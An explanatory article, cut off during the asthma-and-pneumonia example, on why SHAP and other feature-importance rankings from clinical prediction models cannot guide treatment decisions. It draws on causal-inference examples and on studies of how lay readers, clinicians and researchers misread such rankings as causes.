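# Using Model Explanations to Choose Clinical Interventions: The Limits of Acting on Feature Importance in Medical Prediction Models

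## What a feature ranking measures and what a treatment decision needs

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that estimates a patient's probability of an outcome, such as death within a year or a diagnosis of kidney disease, from recorded features like age, laboratory values and prescribed drugs. Many recent models come with an explanation, usually a bar chart that ranks the features by how much each contributed to the prediction. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026) reviewed studies of models for surgical outcomes and found that 56 (29.5%) reported some method of explanation. Of those, 26 used SHAP, a technique that divides a prediction among the features. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of models for sepsis in intensive care, found 64 studies with explanations.

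In a hypothetical case, a doctor enters a 58-year-old woman's record into a model that predicts chronic kidney disease. The model returns a five-year risk of 30%, against an average of 10% for the patients in its data. A chart titled "top contributing factors" shows a bar of 13 percentage points for insulin use and a bar of 7 points for hypertension. The doctor wants to lower her risk. Taking her off insulin, which has the longer bar, would probably harm her, including her kidneys, while treating her blood pressure may well help. The lengths of the bars don't show which step is harmful and which is useful, because of how developers fit the model and how the software computes the chart.

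### How a model comes to rely on a feature

Developers fit a prediction model to the records of past patients whose outcomes they know. The algorithm begins with some rule for turning features into a risk, compares the rule's predictions with what happened to the patients, and adjusts the rule to shrink the discrepancy. It repeats this many times, and the developers then check the result on patients whose records they held back. In the notation of *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026), the target is the function f, out of some set of candidates, that minimizes

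E[ℓ(Y, f(X))]

where X stands for the patient's features, Y for the outcome, and ℓ for a loss, a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from the outcome. The expression contains features, outcomes and errors, and nothing about what causes what. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, point out that an algorithm can reach this goal without any causal knowledge. If a feature correlates with the outcome and adds something to the other features, it lowers the loss, and the algorithm has reason to use it.

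Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018) write in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* that once an expert has chosen the inputs and the output, prediction requires only a large data set, an algorithm and a measure of performance, provided the inputs come before the output in time. Their example is a model that predicts death in heart failure patients. A previous hospitalization may be a useful predictor, but nobody would stop hospitalizing people to reduce mortality. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, a primer for clinicians, gives a simpler example, in which owning bookshelves is associated with having less gum disease. Asking about bookshelves could improve a dental model's predictions because the answer carries information about a household's circumstances, but giving people bookshelves would not protect their teeth.

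Features can also substitute for one another. A kidney model might predict about equally well from insulin use, a diabetes diagnosis code, or a measure of long-term blood sugar. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) studies this situation, known as the Rashomon effect. Two hospitals with equally accurate models could therefore show the same woman different feature rankings, even though her body and her treatment options are the same at both.

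### Permutation importance and SHAP

Permutation importance scores a feature over all patients at once. An analyst computes the model's average loss on a data set, then shuffles a single column, say insulin use, so that each patient receives some other patient's entry, and computes the loss again. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give the score as a difference:

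importance of feature j = average loss with column j shuffled − average loss with the original data

Fisher and colleagues divide the two losses instead and call the ratio model reliance. A ratio of 1 means that scrambling the feature doesn't change the model's loss, and a ratio of 2 means that the loss doubles. Either way, the score measures how much worse the predictions would become if the records lost the information in that column. This is useful, for instance, when a hospital must decide which measurements need high precision. The score doesn't measure what would happen if patients received more or less insulin, because shuffling changes the recorded values of the feature and leaves every outcome as it was.

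SHAP scores the features for one patient. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the rule from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley had proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. The features are the players, and the winnings are the gap between this patient's prediction and the average prediction. Let v(S) be the model's expected prediction when it knows only the features in the set S. The SHAP value of feature j is then

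φ(j) = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × ( v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes j, and M is the total number of features. The difference in parentheses is the change in the prediction when j becomes known in addition to the features in S. The fraction in front of it is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before j. The SHAP value is therefore the average change in the prediction when j is added, taken over all orderings.

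In the two-feature kidney example, the expected prediction is 10% with no information about the patient, 16% given only that she has hypertension, 22% given only that she uses insulin, and 30% given both.

| Order of entry | Hypertension adds | Insulin use adds |
|---|---|---|
| Hypertension, then insulin use | 16 − 10 = 6 | 30 − 16 = 14 |
| Insulin use, then hypertension | 30 − 22 = 8 | 22 − 10 = 12 |
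| Average (the SHAP value) | 7 | 13 |

The two values add up to 20 percentage points, the full difference between 10% and 30%. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They showed that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature contributions, only Shapley values satisfy local accuracy and two other requirements. A missing feature must get a score of zero, and a feature's score must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

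These are rules for dividing credit fairly, and people seem to find them natural. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, told 34 people that a patient's risk of a disease had risen from 20 to 80 after both a fever and a cough were found, and asked them to divide the 60-point increase between the two symptoms. The most popular answer was an equal split, which is also SHAP's answer. However, the participants were only asked to explain the increase, not to estimate how far the risk would fall if the patient took cough medicine.

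A SHAP value can mislead even about the model's own behavior. If the doctor changed the insulin entry from yes to no, the predicted risk would not necessarily drop by the 13 points attributed to insulin. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) show this problem in a heart disease model in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*. Among a group of similar patients, the SHAP value for age rose with age, which suggests that predicted risk would rise too. But when they raised one patient's age and held every other entry fixed, the predicted risk fell. The SHAP values of other features can also depend on age, and a plot for age alone doesn't show those changes. SHAP values reliably show how the prediction changes with a feature only in additive models, where each feature contributes its own separate term.

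### What it means to remove a feature

The quantity v(S) conceals a choice. A model usually needs a value in every field, so to find the prediction "from hypertension alone" the software has to put something into the insulin field. It can draw entries from all patients in the data, which breaks the correlation between insulin use and hypertension. Or it can draw them only from patients who also have hypertension, which respects the correlation. Writing x_S for the known features and X_R for the rest, the alternatives are

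- breaking the correlations: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)], the "marginal" or "interventional" version;
- respecting them: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S], the "conditional" or "observational" version.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the versions agree only when the features are independent of one another, and clinical measurements rarely are.

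*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a minimal example of how the interventional and observational versions disagree. Two yes-or-no features always take the same value, and the model uses only the first. For a patient with a 1 on both, the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is ½, so the scores divide a difference of ½. The interventional version breaks the correlation and gives the full ½ to the first feature. The observational version keeps the correlation and gives each feature ¼, even though the model doesn't use the second. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same pattern in survey data on 25,535 Americans. They trained a linear model of five-year mortality on age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, and left out body mass index. The interventional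 version gave body mass index a score of zero, while the observational version gave it credit because it correlates with the features the model does use.

Borgonovo and colleagues warn that shuffling a feature's values breaks its correlations with other features and can produce unrealistic records, such as retired children or people who left high school before they were born. The model was not trained on such people, so its predictions for them are unreliable, but they still affect the score. This problem affects both permutation importance and SHAP. They propose restricting the shuffling so that each new value is plausible given the patient's other features. The score then reflects only the information that a feature does not share with the others.

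Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice between interventional and observational SHAP depends on the purpose, because the interventional version is "true to the model" and the observational version is "true to the data". Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations but approximated them by treating the features as independent. Janzing and colleagues later argued that this approximation, which gives the interventional version, was the correct definition. The standard software now commonly uses the interventional version.

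The name "interventional SHAP" is unfortunate for medicine because the intervention is on the model's input, not on the patient. Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's true features from the algorithm's corresponding inputs. Normally the features determine the inputs, so if a woman uses insulin, the insulin field is "yes". An intervention, in their sense, breaks that link and sets the field by hand. It relies only on the causal fact that a program's inputs cause its output. Typing "no" into the insulin field changes the predicted risk but does not change the patient. The same is true of acting on counterfactual explanations, which list the input changes that would alter a prediction. Günther and colleagues describe reading interventional SHAP as insight into real-world causes as a common misinterpretation.

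*Challenges and Opportunities of Shapley values in a Clinical Context* (Ter-Minassian, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2023) translates the versions of the Shapley value into clinical questions. The marginal SHAP value gives the expected change in *predicted* probability if a random member of the cohort took on this patient's value of the feature, after also taking on some of her other values. The score therefore depends on the cohort too, and it can be large only because the patient's measurement is unusual for that cohort. In the paper's example, a model adds a cholesterol measure and a fasting blood sugar measure with equal weight. A patient with a zero on both receives −0.5 for cholesterol and −1.5 for blood sugar, only because her blood sugar is farther from the cohort's average.

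### The causal effect

A doctor who is weighing a drug wants to compare what would happen to the patient with it and without it. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) phrases the patient's side of this as "what is my risk if I take statins", a question that ordinary prediction models lack the causal machinery to answer. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for it. The expression do(X=1) means that someone sets X to 1, whatever would otherwise have determined it. The causal effect of X on the outcome Y is

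E[Y | do(X=1)] − E[Y | do(X=0)]

A prediction model learns from a different contrast:

E[Y | X=1] − E[Y | X=0]

The expression compares patients who had X=1 with patients who had X=0. Nobody set X, so these groups may differ in many other respects.

Suppose 1,000 patients have an infection, half of them have a severe case, and doctors give a drug mostly to the patients with severe cases.

| | With the drug | Without the drug |
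|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 120 of 400 die (30%) | 40 of 100 die (40%) |
| Mild cases | 5 of 100 die (5%) | 40 of 400 die (10%) |
| All | 125 of 500 die (25%) | 80 of 500 die (16%) |

In the bottom row, the observed death rate is 9 percentage points higher among patients who received the drug (25%) than among those who did not (16%). We can calculate the causal effect from the table if severity is the only thing that influences both the prescription and the outcome. If all 1,000 patients received the drug, half would die at a rate of 30% and half at a rate of 5%, for an overall rate of 17.5%. If none received it, the two rates would be 40% and 10%, for an overall rate of 25%. The drug would therefore prevent 7.5 deaths per 100 patients.

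The general formula, with Z for severity, is

E[Y | do(X=x)] = Σ E[Y | X=x, Z=z] × P(Z=z)

where the sum runs over the levels of severity. The observed average replaces P(Z=z), the share of severe cases among everyone, with P(Z=z | X=x), the share among those who received treatment x. That substitution is enough to turn a helpful drug into an apparent danger. A model with the drug as its only feature would predict 25% for a treated patient against an average of 20.5%, and SHAP would draw a bar of +4.5 points. The bar describes the model correctly, and it points in the opposite direction from the effect.

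Other features have no effect on the outcome. *Null importance* (2026) defines a feature as causally null when the distribution of the outcome under do(X=x) is the same for every value x. The bookshelf would presumably be causally null for dental outcomes, regardless of its rank in a dental model.

### Four ways for a score and an effect to differ

Epidemiologists record their causal assumptions in diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. These diagrams describe the world, including variables that nobody measured. *Causal evidence in health decision making* explains that leaving out an arrow is also an assumption, because it means that one variable does not cause the other. A few small diagrams can explain most of the problems with feature rankings.

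In the infection example severity is a confounder, a common cause of the feature and the outcome. Its diagram has one arrow from severity to the drug and another from severity to death:

drug ← severity → death

When a feature is a treatment that sicker patients are more likely to receive, epidemiologists call the resulting bias confounding by indication. The sepsis review raises this possibility for vasopressors, drugs that support blood pressure in shock. Vasopressor dose often ranks high in models that predict death from sepsis, and the ranking may reflect how ill the recipients were.

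A mediator lies on the path from a cause to its outcome. Smoking in pregnancy lowers birthweight, and low birthweight raises the risk that an infant dies, so the arrows form a chain:

smoking → birthweight → infant death

When a model includes birthweight, smoking adds less to the prediction and its importance score shrinks. An obstetrician who took the low score to mean that smoking matters little would be wrong, because smoking does part of its harm by lowering birthweight, which has a high score. Hernán and colleagues use this case to show that a model can even reverse the sign of smoking's effect. Among low-birthweight babies, those whose mothers smoked die *less* often than those whose mothers didn't. The usual explanation is that babies who are small for other reasons often have a more dangerous condition. An algorithm that doesn't use the causal diagram could lead readers to conclude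 that smoking protects small babies.

Colliders are harder to see. A collider is a common effect of two variables, so that two arrows meet in it, and selecting patients by it or adjusting for it creates an association between its causes. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, construct an example in which a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes:

breakfast → blood glucose ← diabetes

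In the simulation, 15% of patients have diabetes, and the glucose reading equals 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrate intake at breakfast, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 10. Carbohydrate intake is unrelated to diabetes. After an intake of 100, a healthy person's expected reading is 125. After an intake of 20, it is 93, so a reading of 125 implies a probability of diabetes of about 96%. A model that uses the glucose reading therefore predicts more accurately if it lowers the predicted risk when carbohydrate intake was high. SHAP accordingly gives a high intake a negative score, which it would be absurd to treat as advice to eat more carbohydrates.

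The same diagram contains reverse causation, in which the outcome, or an early stage of it, produces the feature:

diabetes → blood glucose

Glucose has a strongly positive SHAP value here because it is a consequence of the disease, and a drug that lowered this one reading would not undo the diagnosis. In hospital data, it is often unclear which variable is the cause and which is the effect. *Artificial intelligence in gangrenous cholecystitis*, a review of models for a severe gallbladder infection, discusses a model in which low potassium or sodium ranked high. Low potassium or sodium was present in 87.7% of patients with the gangrenous form and 48.1% of the others. The low values might result from the severity of the disease, its treatment, or the timing of the blood samples, if staff took them after the damage had begun. In any of these cases, correcting the values would not necessarily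 protect the gallbladder.

### Description, prediction and explanation

Much of this debate now uses terms from the statistician Galit Shmueli's *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010), which separates three aims of statistical modeling. Descriptive modeling summarizes the structure of a data set compactly. Predictive modeling applies a model to data to predict new or future observations. Explanatory modeling tests causal hypotheses, and the analyst assumes, based on a theory, that the features cause the outcome.

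The aims can call for different models even when the data are the same. Shmueli starts from the standard breakdown of expected prediction error:

expected error = irreducible noise + bias² + estimation variance

Bias is the error from using the wrong form of model, and estimation variance is the error from fitting it to a limited sample. Developers who want to explain an outcome try to keep bias low so that the model resembles the true mechanism. If they only want to predict the outcome, they need to minimize the total error, and may accept more bias in return for a larger cut in variance. A "wrong" model can therefore predict better than the correct one. For instance, leaving out a real but weak cause may improve predictions when the sample is too small to estimate its effect. A feature missing from a feature-importance chart is therefore not shown to be harmless.

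Hernán and colleagues propose a similar division but object to the word "explanation", because a randomized trial can measure the effect of a drug whose mechanism nobody understands. They prefer "counterfactual prediction", the prediction of what would have happened under a different course of action. Their term may be more helpful in the clinic. A model that identifies patients with severe heart failure shows which patients need a treatment decision, but it does not compare a transplant with medical treatment.

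Carriero and colleagues classify feature importance as description rather than explanation, and illustrate the point with a simulated kidney-disease model. A SHAP chart describes how a model combines its inputs and, indirectly, the patterns in the data from which it learned. Replacing a complex model with a transparent one does not change this. Even in an ordinary regression, the assumptions behind a causal reading typically hold for at most one variable, such as the treatment under study. Epidemiologists call the mistake of reading every coefficient as an effect the "Table 2 fallacy". Some developers now include a similar warning with their own models. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, which presents a model of live birth after fertility treatment, cautions that a high SHAP score for embryo quality is no evidence that modifying embryo quality would change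 the chance of a birth.

Feature rankings can help researchers decide what to test next. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes out of 1,000, plus noise, using real gene measurements from leukemia patients. SHAP rankings recovered the 40 genes much better than chance, and the observational version of SHAP did best. But the simulation was designed so that genes affected the response, the response did not affect the genes, and no hidden factor affected both. These conditions aren't guaranteed in hospital records. For example, insulin use appears in the records because a doctor has already diagnosed diabetes, so the prescription gives the model information about the disease that its other inputs may lack.

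## How clinicians, researchers and lay readers turn explanations into causal beliefs

A feature ranking can lead to a harmful treatment decision only if someone reads it as a list of causes. The type of evidence that people do this differs by audience. Psychologists and computer scientists have run experiments with lay people. In interviews and focus groups, doctors and nurses have described what they would do with an explanation. Researchers who build prediction models interpret their own predictors in journal articles.

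### Lay readers

People often reason about causes by imagining alternatives. If a runner loses a race after taking a painkiller that causes fatigue, people blame the painkiller more when they know the runner could have taken one without that side effect. A counterfactual explanation has a similar form, since it states how the input would have had to differ for the model to make a different prediction. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, suspected that readers would therefore take such explanations as claims about the world, and tested this in two online experiments with a total of 364 people.

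In the first experiment, 93 people from the UK and Ireland had to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. They considered nine features of an employee. An advanced degree plausibly raises a person's pay, while an office plant presumably has no effect on it. Expensive clothes and a penthouse apartment are more likely to result from a high salary than to cause one.

Tešić and Hahn randomly assigned participants to three groups. The control group read nothing about AI. The prediction group learned that an AI system used these features and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. The explanation group learned the same and also read a counterfactual sentence about each feature, for example that if Tom had owned an office plant, the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000.

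Participants then answered questions about each feature on a scale from 0 to 100. One question measured belief in the feature's predictive value by asking whether employees who have it also earn more. Another measured willingness to act by asking whether the participant would recommend that Tom acquire the feature to try to raise his salary. The distinction matters because a participant can reasonably believe that penthouse tenants earn more and still advise Tom not to rent a penthouse.

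Participants who read the explanations were more willing to recommend acting on the features than those in the prediction or control groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. Both AI groups believed more strongly than the control group that the features were predictive, but the explanations did not raise this belief significantly beyond the level produced by the prediction alone. The explanation group's greater willingness to act therefore did not simply reflect a stronger belief in the features as predictors.

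The effect was small, with group membership accounting for about 3% of the variation in the answers. The groups did not differ significantly on the advanced degree or on the choice between the public and private sector. Most people probably already believed that these affect pay, so an explanation could do little to persuade them. The difference came from the other seven features, where there is less common-sense reason to act. In the second experiment, with 271 new participants, those who read explanations were again more willing to act.

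Tešić and Hahn used invented features, and each explanation mentioned only one of them. They expect explanations to influence causal beliefs less when the explanations are more complicated, and more when people know little about the subject. Neither experiment tested these expectations. If both are right, a patient reading a single sentence about an unfamiliar blood test would be more likely to make this mistake than a specialist looking at a chart of twenty features.

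Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *EUCA*, saw similar reasoning about bar charts of feature importance. In 2019 they interviewed 32 adults in the Vancouver area with no technical knowledge of AI, and showed them cards with mock-ups of different explanations. In one task, participants imagined that a program had predicted their risk of diabetes and that they wanted to lower it. One participant said that the chart showed the most important factors, "so you could target the biggest factors." Another saw that body weight ranked above exercise and planned to change what they ate rather than go to the gym every day.

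One participant preferred to focus on blood sugar rather than calorie intake, because blood sugar seemed to add more to the predicted risk. But what people eat affects their blood sugar, so blood sugar is a mediator, like birthweight in the smoking example. Ignoring calories because blood sugar has the longer bar could mean giving up one of the practical ways to lower blood sugar.

Jin and colleagues report that "some" participants read the charts causally, but give no count. The bars in the charts were also placeholders that did not necessarily resemble a real model's output. The interviews are more useful for showing when people make this mistake. Participants usually made it when they were looking for a way to improve the predicted outcome, as a doctor with a high-risk patient would be.

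In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues studied a related mistake, in which people draw conclusions about a model that its explanation doesn't support. They showed 200 people in the UK, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning, explanations of models that classify a person's risk of a chronic disease as high or low. After each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation contained enough information to settle one statement but not the other, for which the right answer was "cannot infer."

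For instance, a bar chart showed how important each feature was to a diabetes model overall, but not whether the feature raised or lowered the predicted risk. A reader therefore could not judge the statement that a higher body mass index and more insulin would raise the model's predicted risk. In the first part of the test, which used statements that could be judged from the explanations, the participants' accuracy was as follows.

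| Explanation | Correct answers about what it showed |
|---|---|
| Plot of the prediction as two features vary | 85% |
| Bar chart of feature importance | 68% |
| Counterfactual sentence | 53% |
| The model itself, as an equation or a decision tree | 50% |

Accuracy was much lower on statements that went beyond the explanations. Participants did best with counterfactual sentences, at 39%, compared with 33% for random guessing among three answers. They did significantly worse with each of the other explanations. The gap between understanding an explanation and avoiding over-reading it was widest for the plot and the bar chart, which participants understood best.

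People who wrongly drew a conclusion were also more confident than people who recognized that they couldn't draw one. Understanding the explanations did not seem to prevent this mistake, since participants who scored well on what the explanations showed did not do significantly better on what the explanations left open.

The ranking of the explanations is less certain than the general problem, partly because each explanation came with its own statements, and some statements may have been harder to judge than others. The bar chart did clearly worse than counterfactual sentences, but in the main analysis it was not significantly worse than the model itself.

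Counterfactual sentences did comparatively well in one study and badly in another, but the two studies measured different mistakes. Xuan and colleagues checked whether readers inferred too much about the model, for example that the features in a counterfactual sentence were the most important ones. Tešić and Hahn checked whether readers would act on the sentence in the real world.

### Doctors and nurses

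Clinicians know far more about the body than these participants knew about salaries or models, which should help them reject absurd advice. But they are also responsible for acting on a high risk. Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser (2020) described an early example of this need to act in *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations*. In 2019 they held focus groups in which 21 doctors and nurses in pediatric critical care in Pittsburgh discussed SHAP charts for a model that predicted death in hospital.

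The doctors wanted the charts to help them assess patients and decide whom to see first. The nurses wanted information they could act on directly, such as an alert to an important change or a reason to intervene or call a doctor. Several comments were requests for ways to reduce the risk. Barda and colleagues suggested that developers could pair predictions with recommended actions, which hospitals have since tried.

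Some of the charts grouped features by type of assessment. Barda and colleagues reasoned that people may prefer explanations with controllable causes, and that laboratory tests are modifiable while demographic features are not. Staff can often change a laboratory value, but the value may still be only a sign of the disease, as low potassium may be in a patient with a gangrenous gallbladder. A display that separates modifiable from fixed features removes some useless suggestions, such as making the patient younger, but it doesn't separate causes from signs.

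The word "why" is similarly ambiguous. Barda and colleagues argue that a clinician can intervene to prevent a predicted death only by knowing why the model predicts it. But a SHAP chart explains only the prediction, and the clinician has to treat whatever is making the child deteriorate. Barda and colleagues acknowledged the general limit, stating that their framework was for models based on statistical associations, not models that test causes.

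Clinicians in the focus groups also resisted a misleading explanation. A low score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, can raise a child's predicted risk of death. The participants said a low score would worry them less if staff had sedated and paralyzed the child before measuring it. They knew that these treatments could cause a low score, and they wanted the display to include treatments so they could make such judgments. Their causal reasoning was sound, and it depended on information from outside the explanation.

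Intensive care staff in Australia also described using explanations cautiously. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, 2026) reports 2024 interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses about a tool that warns when a patient is deteriorating. Ten of the 14 wanted explanations to contain actionable information. They preferred trends in signs such as breathing rate and blood pressure to routine facts such as length of stay. One nurse said everyone already knows that long stays bring more complications.

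For most of them, however, the action was to go and look at the patient. Twelve participants said an explanation should prompt a review, or that they would weigh it alongside other facts about the patient. A senior doctor trusted the tool to list the patients who needed attention first, but would not trust it to choose a drug or a dose.

The clinicians' reaction to conflicting explanations fits this use. Interviewers showed them cases in which two methods explained the same correct alert with different top factors, or ranked the factors differently. This did not greatly trouble the clinicians, as long as the alert was right. If an explanation only prompts a doctor to check on the patient, it may not matter much whether breathing rate or blood pressure comes first, but the order would matter a great deal if the top factor determined the treatment.

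In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany. They showed the participants a prototype that estimates the risk of decompensation, a sudden worsening of heart failure, from seven blood values. The participants saw a SHAP chart, a table of counterfactual explanations and a simple rule for the same patient, and 12 of the 15 liked the SHAP chart best.

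Four participants thought the SHAP chart helped in choosing specific treatment steps, and six thought the counterfactual table did. One cardiologist would factor the SHAP chart "into medication dosing" and look into problems such as anemia or iron deficiency. Another said the counterfactual table "shows which therapeutic paths we should pursue" to lower the patient's risk.

These plans aren't equally risky. Testing for iron deficiency in a patient with low hemoglobin is routine and would give the doctor new information. A doctor who adjusts a dose because of a bar in a chart is assuming that the bar reflects an effect the drug can change.

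Other participants saw the danger. The counterfactual table included scenarios in which a higher hemoglobin level lowered the predicted risk, and a cardiologist warned that this might lead someone to give a blood transfusion, which "wouldn't be the right step." The internist objected that doctors cannot directly influence NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, although it was one of the model's main predictors. Six participants also misread the table at first, taking its separate scenarios for measurements of one patient over time.

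The interviews don't establish how often doctors would make a wrong decision. The interviewers' optional questions included whether an explanation gave guidance on how to act, which may have encouraged participants to find some. No one used the prototype to treat a patient, and Haas and colleagues trained its model on only 118 patients. Still, specialists looking at the same case disagreed about whether a counterfactual explanation was a guide to therapy.

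Their objections also show that expertise protects best against bad causal inferences when doctors already understand a feature's role. A cardiologist knows enough about transfusions and NT-proBNP to reject a bad inference from either. Expertise protects less when a model ranks an unfamiliar feature highly, or a familiar one whose effect is plausible but unproven. These are the cases in which an explanation appears to offer the doctor something new.

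A direct test would resemble the salary experiment, with researchers giving clinicians the same prediction with or without an explanation and comparing their beliefs about what a treatment would do. Neither the focus groups nor the interviews did this. The nearest evidence is a 2012 survey described in *Prediction or causality?* (Ramspek, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2021). Zalpuri and colleagues asked 435 people at an international conference on blood transfusion to interpret a regression model whose variables had been chosen automatically for their statistical association with the outcome. Forty percent thought this selection method was a valid way to adjust for confounding. The survey didn't test SHAP charts, but it suggests that professional training doesn't reliably prevent the confusion.

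### Researchers

Journal articles provide firmer numbers, because a reviewer can compare a study's aim with its conclusions. Ramspek and colleagues examined 180 observational studies from leading journals, 30 from each of six medical fields. They found that 46 studies (26%) conflated prediction with causal research, meaning that they mixed the aims, methods or interpretation of the two.

| Aim of the study | Studies | With conflation | Most common mistake |
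|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the effect of a cause | 127 | 28 (22%) | Choosing variables to adjust for by their statistical association with the outcome (25 studies) |
| Predict an outcome | 47 | 18 (38%) | Reading predictors as causes (14 studies) |
| Both | 6 | 0 | None |

The headline figure of 46 therefore covers mistakes in both directions. Of the 47 prediction studies, 14 (30%) gave their predictors a causal meaning, which is the mistake closest to the misuse of feature importance and the same one as the Table 2 fallacy. The researchers often identified modifiable predictors and suggested changing them to improve patients' prognosis.

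One of the studies presented a score for predicting dementia in older people. The paper reported that a higher body mass index showed some protective effects, and that the score could help people prevent or delay dementia. But the study selected its predictors statistically, and the link with body mass index might be reverse causation, in which early dementia makes people lose weight.

Another study found that markers of inflammation predicted heart and artery disease, and proposed that future research evaluate them as targets for treatment. Ramspek and colleagues also counted this study as conflated. It is a milder case, because the proposed research could show that the treatment doesn't work.

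A 2025 review of tuberculosis research found a much higher rate, with 32 of 40 studies conflating prediction and causation. Of the 30 predictive studies, 19 proposed intervening on predictors.

Neither result gives a rate for medicine as a whole. The tuberculosis review covers 40 studies of a single disease. Ramspek and colleagues took their studies from top-ranked journals, starting with the January 2018 issues, and one reviewer made most of the classifications. Their rate ranged from zero among the 30 studies in general and internal medicine to 40% in the field where conflation was most common. Conflation was somewhat less common in journals with a higher impact factor, so a sample of lower-impact journals might have produced a higher figure.

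Authors' training may play a part. Only 22% of the conflated studies listed an epidemiology department among the authors' affiliations, compared with 43% of the others. SHAP charts are unlikely to explain the mistakes in the 2018 sample, because Lundberg and Lee had published SHAP only in 2017. Researchers were already reading regression coefficients causally, and they can now read SHAP charts the same way.

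### What a warning can achieve

An obvious remedy is to tell readers that an explanation isn't causal. Jin and colleagues recommend that designers warn users that changing an important feature may not change the real outcome. Tešić and Hahn tested such a warning in their second experiment. They repeated the salary task with control, prediction and explanation groups, and showed the warning to half of the participants in each.

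The explanation group's warning stated that AI systems learn correlations, and that a feature correlated with a high salary does not necessarily cause one. It also stated that the explanations describe these correlations and do not identify the features that raise a salary. Participants saw the warning on a separate page and received a reminder before answering the questions.

The warning partly worked. Among people who read explanations, those who also read the warning were less willing to recommend acting on the features (p = 0.01, meaning a difference this large would be unlikely if the warning had no effect). Their answers no longer differed significantly from those of people who saw only the prediction. Tešić and Hahn published charts and significance tests but no average difference in points, so the size of the correction is uncertain. The warning did not significantly change participants'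 belief in the features' predictive value, which is reassuring because it gave them no reason to doubt that value.

But the warning did not fully undo the AI system's effect. Tešić and Hahn's detailed comparisons show that people who received both the explanation and the warning were still more willing to act than the control groups. In this experiment, the prediction alone had also raised willingness to act, and the warning made no significant difference to people who had seen only the prediction. Apparently, learning that an AI system used a feature was enough to make changing that feature seem somewhat more worthwhile.

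A one-line disclaimer under a SHAP chart would probably have less effect. The participants in the experiment read several sentences, with a reminder, then answered immediately. A busy doctor may skip the disclaimer, or stop noticing it after seeing it on every chart for a month. But doctors may need less reminding than lay people that correlation is not causation. The experiment can't show the combined effect of these differences, because its participants were lay people giving advice about a salary.

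Even if every reader remembered it, a general warning would not show them which features to doubt. The warning made readers less willing to act on almost all the features, although some of them, such as an advanced degree, may really raise a person's pay. Such a warning would lead the doctor in the kidney example to distrust both bars, without showing that one of them points to a useful treatment.

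## Asthma and pneumonia: a dangerous condition that lowered predicted risk

In the best-known case of a misleading feature, the researchers knew which feature to doubt. During the 1990s, a team at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University built models to predict which patients with pneumonia, a lung infection, would die. One model contained a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death than other patients. Asthma narrows the airways, so it should make a lung infection more dangerous, but the patients with asthma in these hospitals had in fact died less often.

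### The pneumonia project

The team wanted to find patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) gives two reasons: pneumonia led to more than 900,000 US hospital admissions in 1987, at a cost of over $3 billion, and people with mild cases are usually more comfortable at home.

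Their data covered 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. They used 46 features from the start of each patient's hospital stay, including age, asthma, blood pressure, laboratory values and X-ray findings. About 11% of the patients died in the hospital. The team fitted the models to 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

Cooper and colleagues compared eight methods, including a neural network, a program that learns if-then rules, and logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. They checked how many of the patients each model expected to survive had died. Among the roughly 30% of patients that each model rated at lowest risk, fewer than 1.5% had died.

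Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, adapted the rule-learning program to the decision about home treatment. Labeling a patient who dies as low-risk is a much worse error than labeling a patient who survives as high-risk, so they penalized the first error more heavily. With a penalty ratio of 30 to 1, the rules labeled 1,521 of the test patients (35%) as low-risk. Of these, 15 (1%) had died, which was about the death rate that the project's clinicians considered acceptable.

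*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) made the asthma rule widely known. Rich Caruana had worked on the original project. According to the paper, hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher than average.

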